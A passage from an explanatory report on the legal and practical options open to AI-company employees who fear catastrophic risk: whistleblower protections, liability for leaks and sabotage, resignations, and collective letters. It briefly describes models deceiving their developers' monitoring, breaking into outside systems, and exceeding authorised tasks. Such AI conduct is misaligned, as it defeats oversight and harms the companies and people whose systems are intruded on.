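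Even a fully protected report might not lead to action. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger if no law has been broken, according to LawAI, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from January 2027, which will give outsiders some evidence of whether employees use the law.

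### The European rules

EU law also requires a suspected breach, but the AI Act counts more kinds of dangerous conduct as breaches. Companies that provide the most advanced models must address the risk of humans losing control of them, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. An engineer who reasonably believes that a company has ignored this risk can therefore report a suspected breach, even if the model has not harmed anyone.

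The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, according to Koivula and Koch. Since 2 August 2026, it has explicitly protected people who report AI Act violations from retaliation. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or to public authorities, and they can go public in limited circumstances, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or if the whistleblower reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had a proper reason for its actions. Each member state sets its own penalties and compensation rules.

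The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for advanced models, has a confidential online tool for whistleblowers. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That could be too slow for someone who expects a disaster next week.

The EU's AI Office has more power to act on a report than California's agencies do. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can get access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Whistleblowers could tell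 it what to ask for. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

These rules give limited help to staff in San Francisco. AIWI says protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer with a Californian contract could report confidentially to the AI Office, but probably couldn't use the directive to challenge a dismissal.

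### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would close much of the gap across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover violations of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo.

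The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, if they reasonably believed they were reporting a violation or a security weakness. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague with the power to act, but the bill does not list journalists. It would protect only a "lawful act", so an employee who committed a crime to obtain evidence could not claim its protection for doing so.

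A dismissed whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. A whistleblower who won would be entitled to their old job, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. If the job had paid $400,000 a year and the case took 18 months, the company would owe $1.2 million, double the $600,000 in lost pay, before interest and other compensation. Employees couldn't sign away these rights, and a company couldn't force them into private arbitration first.

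Neither S. 1792 nor a nearly identical version had become law by early December 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed the second version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House text of that bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December, so the amendment was not yet in force even if negotiators had kept it.

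### Whether federal law would override California's

S. 1792 contains no clause overriding state law, so employees in California could probably use both its protections and those in the state's SB 53. Broader federal proposals are a greater threat to SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it.

In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This appears to cover SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive as employment law, but they would protect less without those requirements, because employees would have fewer breaches to report. California's general whistleblower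 law would probably be unaffected.

Senate negotiators were also considering a bill that would override state AI laws. They had published no text, so its effect on whistleblowers was unknown (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by late September, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had issued an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. SB 53 therefore still applied in early December 2026.

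### One engineer's five choices

Suppose an engineer in California helps train a large company's newest model. While staff use the model for ordinary work, it deceives the software that monitors it. She concludes that the model is dangerously uncontrolled, but her manager wants to keep using it.

| What she does | California law | EU law, if it governs her contract | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
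| Reports internally | Protected if she is a covered employee or reports suspected lawbreaking | Protected if she reports a suspected breach of EU law | Protected |
| Tells a regulator | Protected on the same conditions, if she chooses the right agency | Protected on the same condition | Protected |
| Tells a journalist | Generally unprotected | Protected in limited circumstances | Unprotected |
| Publishes the weights | Unprotected | Almost certainly unprotected | Unprotected |
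| Damages a training run | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

An employee whose job includes managing the model's risks is probably a covered employee under SB 53 and can report the danger to her manager or the attorney general. An employee who only makes training faster may need to identify a breach of the law, and a missed reporting deadline under SB 53 could be one. The law treats a model's deception of its developer's monitoring outside a test as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. An employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has missed that deadline can report the violation, whatever her job.

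An employee may need to show the regulator confidential documents. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover someone who reports a danger but no violation. If she is a covered employee and her report is protected, SB 53 would stop her company from enforcing a contract against her for making it, but she would be safer if she could also point to a suspected violation.

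If she gives the same documents to a journalist, she loses most of this protection in California, even if the regulator has ignored her. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The constitutional right to free speech generally doesn't stop a private company from dismissing her, because it restricts the government. In the EU she would have a better case if the authorities had failed to act or the danger was imminent.

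Publishing a model's weights would be much harder to defend than giving a journalist a memo. If someone used the weights to kill people, the unauthorised release would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

No whistleblower law would cover an employee who damages a training run, because sabotage is not a form of reporting. An earlier protected report wouldn't excuse the sabotage either. The company could cite the sabotage as a legitimate, independent reason for dismissing the employee.

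### Liability for leaking and sabotage

Both a leak and sabotage would usually break the employee's contract. The company could ask a court to block further disclosures and award compensation for its losses. An employee who ruined months of computing on expensive chips could owe far more than they would ever earn.

A leak may also break trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased model weights normally meet this test. A company can sue over an unauthorised disclosure even if the employee made no money from it, so a wish to prevent extinction wouldn't be a defence.

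Criminal theft of trade secrets has a narrower definition. US prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. An employee who published a model's weights for free could say they wanted to expose a danger and didn't want anyone to profit. Prosecutors could answer that the employee knew rival companies would use the model. It isn't clear which side would win.

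In the leading recent case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He had taken confidential information about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, including one he founded. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and carries up to 15 years in prison per count. Ding wanted to build a competing business, and nothing suggests that he was motivated by fear of extinction. His conviction shows that prosecutors take the theft of AI secrets seriously, but it doesn't settle how a court would treat someone who leaked them as a warning.

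Computer-crime law is a greater risk for saboteurs than for leakers. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their authorised access under the main federal computer-crime law merely by misusing information they were allowed to obtain. A leaker who had permission to open a file might escape that charge. But the same law separately forbids intentionally damaging a computer system without authorisation, even by someone who is allowed to use it. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, a system administrator who had deleted his employer's files. He had argued that his job authorised him to delete files, but the court found that it didn't authorise him to harm the company.

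A first offence of intentional damage can carry up to ten years in prison. In August 2025 a court sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years for sabotaging his employer's network. He apparently acted out of a grudge after the company reduced his responsibilities. A judge might be more lenient towards an AI employee who sincerely wanted to save lives. But federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, and a training run at a leading company can be very expensive.

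### The necessity defence

A saboteur on trial might admit the damage but argue that it prevented something worse. A familiar example of the necessity defence is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The legal test is narrower than the moral one. American courts differ in the details, but a defendant generally has to show that:

1. they chose the lesser of two evils
2. they acted to prevent imminent harm
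3. they reasonably expected the act to prevent that harm
4. they had no lawful alternative.

Human extinction is plainly a greater evil than a ruined training run, but the saboteur would struggle to meet the other three requirements. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so the danger is unlikely to count as imminent. The replacement effect makes it hard to show that damaging one company's project would prevent extinction. The employee would also have had lawful alternatives, such as resigning, telling a regulator or campaigning for a new law. Better whistleblower protection would add another, which would weaken the defence further.

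The Vermont Supreme Court considered similar fears in *State v. Warshow* (1980). Protesters had blocked the gates of a nuclear power station to keep workers from restarting it, citing the dangers of radiation, nuclear waste and a serious accident. The court rejected their necessity defence because the long-term dangers were not imminent and the protesters hadn't shown that an accident was about to happen. An AI-company employee who feared a model that was not yet fully trained would face the same objection.

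The federal appeals court for California and other western states went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Protesters had disrupted a tax office because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break one law to protest against something else, because Congress can always change a policy and so protesters always have a lawful alternative. A saboteur could reply that they were trying to stop a dangerous machine, not to influence Congress. Even if a judge agreed, the saboteur would still have to meet the ordinary test for necessity.

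Climate protesters have had slightly more success with the necessity defence. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, and a jury convicted him of burglary. A state appeals court overturned the conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had wrongly stopped him from presenting the defence. Ward had spent decades trying lawful methods, and the court thought a jury should decide whether he had any reasonable alternative left. But in 2021 the state's Supreme Court refused the defence to a minister who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil, because he had lawful alternatives.

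Juries can also be sympathetic when they hear the argument. In England in 2008, a jury acquitted six Greenpeace protesters of criminal damage after they painted a power station's chimney. The protesters relied on a different defence, which allows people to damage property to protect other property in immediate need of protection. They had acted openly, and nobody could reasonably accuse them of letting a less careful rival take over the project. An employee who sabotaged an AI company might not be allowed to present a necessity defence to a US federal jury. In 2001 the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise the defence at all when Congress hasn't provided one.

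The defence would be much more plausible in a real emergency. Suppose a model was attacking hospital computers, nobody with authority could be reached, and an engineer shut down the machines running it. The shutdown could stop harm that was already happening, and there would be no time to send a report. Secretly damaging a training run because the finished model might kill people years later is very different.

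## Refusing, resigning and organising openly

An employee who couldn't defend secret sabotage in court can still refuse the work openly, leave the company or try to persuade colleagues to act together. These options are mostly lawful, and they let the company and the public respond.

### Refusing particular work

Some professions have a written right to refuse some kinds of work. Since the 1970s, for example, US federal law has let many doctors and nurses decline to take part in abortions. Whistleblowing policies like those at OpenAI and Anthropic protect an engineer who reports a danger, but they don't excuse her from working on it.

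An employee with no right to refuse work depends mainly on her manager's goodwill. Most US states let employees sue if a company dismisses them for refusing to break the law, but building a dangerous model may be legal. US employers must also try to accommodate religious objections, including moral beliefs that someone holds as strongly as a religion. A pacifist might use this rule to stay off a weapons project, but a researcher who expects AI to escape human control would find it harder to use, because that expectation is a prediction rather than a religious or moral belief.

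British law may offer more protection. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that discrimination law could protect a belief in man-made climate change and in the moral duties that follow from it. Staff at Google DeepMind in London could try the same argument for a belief in AI extinction risk, though winning it wouldn't give them a general right to choose their tasks.

Military contracts have led to several open refusals. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Bloomberg reported that a group of Google engineers had also refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military work, and that managers postponed it.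 But other contractors carried on with Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own employers to hold to the same limits. OpenAI made an agreement with the military that it said ruled out those uses, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March because she thought the company had not deliberated enough before agreeing.

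Refusing to work on a military contract is easier than refusing work that might lead to extinction. An engineer can stay off one contract and do something else, but if she fears the company's next general-purpose model, most of the other jobs open to her would also support it in some way.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private.

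According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Coxon said in the later posts that the final stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway".

Coxon warned about where competition would lead but did not accuse Anthropic of a particular offence. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would lead a company to cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable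 AI*, he told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027.

Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic equity would have vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he had accepted a financial cost, which made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

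Besides Hubinger and Marks, the Anthropic researcher Joe Benton supported Coxon, calling his account "broadly accurate". Two safety employees at OpenAI said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, he had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and rejected his remedy.

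By then Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. All three gave similar warnings. paddo attributes Coxon's far greater reach to the senior colleagues who publicly confirmed what he had said. That is plausible, but the audience was also already alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public less than two months earlier, and by OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra days before he spoke.

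Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders was already working on the bill when Coxon resigned, so the resignation drew attention to it but didn't prompt it.

### Criticism of Coxon

Some critics thought Coxon had too little experience to judge Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months. His short stay is a good reason for caution about his description of Anthropic's culture, but Hubinger and Marks knew the company better and confirmed much of it. His forecast about losing control is a separate matter. He worked on making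 models more capable, and agreement from colleagues shows that the fear is common without showing that it is correct.

Others suspected a publicity campaign, because the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post and three AI-policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo thinks an ordinary press embargo explains the timing. Coxon evidently planned the announcement, but that doesn't make it insincere.

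Gizmodo pointed out that the former Anthropic researcher had revealed no secrets, which he acknowledged. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he didn't tell people what to do about the danger. He had suggested a temporary ban but gave ordinary readers little idea of how to help bring one about. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, rejected the premise, calling extinction a story the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

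Anthropic's first account gave some support to security experts who saw the summer's break-ins as a familiar problem. In July, the company described three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It treated them mainly as operational failures, because the tests had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Hall reports that after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. That change brought the company closer to Coxon's view, though reckless behaviour in a test is still far from causing extinction.

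### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He had joined it at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that security officers accused him of spying and that he had to agree not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. They heard instead that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

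The United States tested its first bomb about seven months after Rotblat left. One physicist's departure was unlikely to delay a project of that size, and a secret departure couldn't persuade anyone else to reconsider. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped found in 1957 and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

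Coxon made his reasons public at once, so he could hope to influence the project he was leaving. It is too early to tell whether he will have as much influence as Rotblat, who worked on disarmament for decades.

Rotblat also had a clear reason for joining, and left when it no longer applied. He wrote that many colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, and that others put off the moral question until after the war. An AI employee who stays because they believe a rival would be more dangerous could decide in advance what evidence would prove that belief wrong, so that they don't stay after their reason no longer applies.

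### The plea to quit, and the replies

In a forum post called *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a writer begged employees of AI companies to resign and supplied the text of a resignation email. The writer thought the employees could see through their leaders' promises of a prosperous future, and that the disaster would not happen if they quit.

One commenter put the chance that AI would kill everyone at over 50% but still advised worried employees to stay in their jobs. The commenter argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the work and care much less about extinction. It would be better, in the commenter's view, for worried employees to be there when enough of their colleagues were ready to demand a pause, or at least a large shift of resources to alignment.

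The replacement effect makes this a serious objection, because an employee who stays may contribute little more to the race than a replacement would. Even a little influence over safety could make up for that, but only if the employee uses it. Someone who keeps waiting for a better moment contributes to the danger in the meantime, while AI may be taking over the work that gives researchers their bargaining power.

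Another reader objected to the tone, saying that it is irritating and often false to tell people that they already agree with you and are deceiving themselves. Many employees sincerely believe that their work reduces the risk, so a plea that ignores this belief is unlikely to persuade them.

Resigning can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and the company they started in 2021 became one of OpenAI's main competitors in the race they feared. If the most worried people keep leaving a company, the remaining employees will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. And when a safety researcher leaves, their work may be done less well or not at all.

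A person who quits no longer has to defend the employer or fear dismissal. But former employees usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. The case for quitting is therefore strongest for a capabilities researcher who has little influence and can explain the decision publicly. A safety researcher with real authority has more to lose by leaving.

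### Speaking publicly while staying

In a 2025 online debate about whether safety researchers should speak out, one participant argued that they didn't have to choose between influence and honesty. He thought politicians were confused because people at AI companies spoke of risks but rarely said that they wished everyone, including their own employer, would stop. He also thought that even a dozen respected people at one company saying this could make it easier for others to do the same.

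A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and doubted that a few more voices would matter when famous scientists had already given the same warning. He would have been shocked if more than 50 employees across the companies said openly that everything should stop. A company might also withdraw an outspoken researcher's permission to give interviews. He thought an internal memo or a discussion of alarming test results was more likely to change colleagues' minds.

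His opponent replied that this would leave the public too optimistic. Companies cite their alignment research as a reason to let them continue, so researchers who hide their doubts help to justify the race. He thought it would be better to leave and say why than to keep a job that required silence.

Hubinger and Marks were senior and still at Anthropic, so they could confirm what Coxon said about its staff in a way outsiders couldn't. But neither was calling for the company to close, and their chief executive largely agreed with them. Their example is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat someone who campaigned against its next model.

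### Why acting together is different

A company can replace one researcher more easily than half its research staff. Dismissing a large group would also be expensive and embarrassing, and each member is safer because managers can't single out one troublemaker. Acting together reduces the unilateralist's curse, because one person's misjudgement can't start a strike that requires a majority vote.

The clearest example is from OpenAI. In November 2023, after the board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. Many of them also stood to lose money if the company fell apart, whereas employees who went on strike over extinction risk would probably be acting against their financial interests. In September 2026 Anthropic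 was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

A strike at only one company would have the same weakness as sabotage there, because a rival could take the lead. Employees could avoid this with a conditional pledge, in which each researcher promises to stop work only if, say, 60% of researchers at every leading company make the same promise. Nobody would lose pay or give a rival an advantage until enough people had joined. One Anthropic employee wrote in the 2025 debate that they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other companies felt as they did, but they didn't expect this. Another participant asked whether anyone had approached staff at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, who would also have to join for the pledge to slow the whole field.

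### What a strike or work-to-rule would need

Strikers would need a demand that the company could meet and outsiders could check. "Make AI safe" is too vague to end a strike. It would be clearer to demand that no AI system help train its successor until independent reviewers have approved the plan. Models already in use would still need monitoring, so the strikers would also have to keep essential safety work going, just as striking nurses often provide emergency cover.

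An announced work-to-rule, in which researchers might refuse unpaid overtime or do only the tasks in their contracts, would be milder. But many have broad job descriptions and no fixed hours, so they would have to define the "rule" themselves. They could instead announce that they would refuse only to automate AI research, which would be closer to collective conscientious objection.

US law protects some of these methods better than others. Employees generally have a legal right to strike over pay or working conditions, though their employer can hire permanent replacements. The right might not cover a strike purely about the danger of the company's product, and it doesn't cover supervisors, who could include some senior researchers. An employer can generally dismiss employees who deliberately slow down their work, even if they do it openly. A separate rule protects people who stop work because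 their workplace is abnormally dangerous, but the courts require objective evidence. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone would struggle to show that the danger is at the workplace. In Britain, too, a lawful strike has to concern matters such as pay, conditions or dismissals.

Readers of *Do you work at an AI lab?* discussed forming a union. One thought that a strike would get people fired at the time but might achieve something in a year or two. The post's author replied that the publicity would make dismissals too embarrassing. But in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests at its offices against a contract with the Israeli government, though those protesters had occupied workspaces. Another worry was that a union would put salaries ahead of preventing extinction. That could easily happen, since a union has to represent members who disagree about AI but share an interest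 in pay.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. They warned that automated AI research might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field.

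The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option of a pause later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signatories' comments, preserved in a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), show that they had different reasons for signing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who worked on pre-training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people at every company, in both America and China, knew the others also wanted to slow down.

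The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate of the share of staff who signed in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff, from LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These figures are rough. The DeepMind row compares signatories from anywhere in Google with DeepMind's staff alone, so the true share of DeepMind staff who signed is lower. The headcounts also include people in sales and other non-research jobs. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed, so the signatories had more influence than the same number of typical employees would. Still, if every signatory had gone on strike, about nine in ten Anthropic employees and an even larger share at the other companies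 would have stayed at work.

About three-quarters of the original signatories gave their names, whereas all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. The number of signatories gave some protection, but the new statement was also much less risky to sign because senior executives had signed it too. It therefore doesn't show that hundreds of employees would publicly oppose their managers.

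Nate Soares, who works on AI extinction risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was too soft. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing wouldn't begin by saying that it could greatly improve people's commutes. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. The organisers accepted a weaker demand to get a larger group.

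One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the statement would work, because employees have power over their managers but little over the US government, and compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender, but the petition didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Another reader, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, thought such statements were very useful because politicians could cite them to justify acting.

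### What happened afterwards

Executives spoke more openly about slowing down in the following months. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He favoured both voluntary restraint and binding rules. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

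The companies' actions were less consistent. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. The US government was not persuaded either. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

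In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Jain had signed the July statement, but there is no public evidence that the statement, Coxon's resignation or any other pressure from employees led to the decision, and the test failure OpenAI cited is enough to explain it.

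The decision shows that safety staff working through official channels can sometimes stop a release. It didn't stop the development of more powerful models, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Executives made more specific proposals that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for laws that would let the government block risky training, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

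These proposals are much closer to what worried employees had asked for than anything the companies offered in 2024. Employees may have helped cause this change, but executives had also seen their own models break into other companies' systems, and some had signed the July statement themselves. The public record doesn't show how much each influence mattered.
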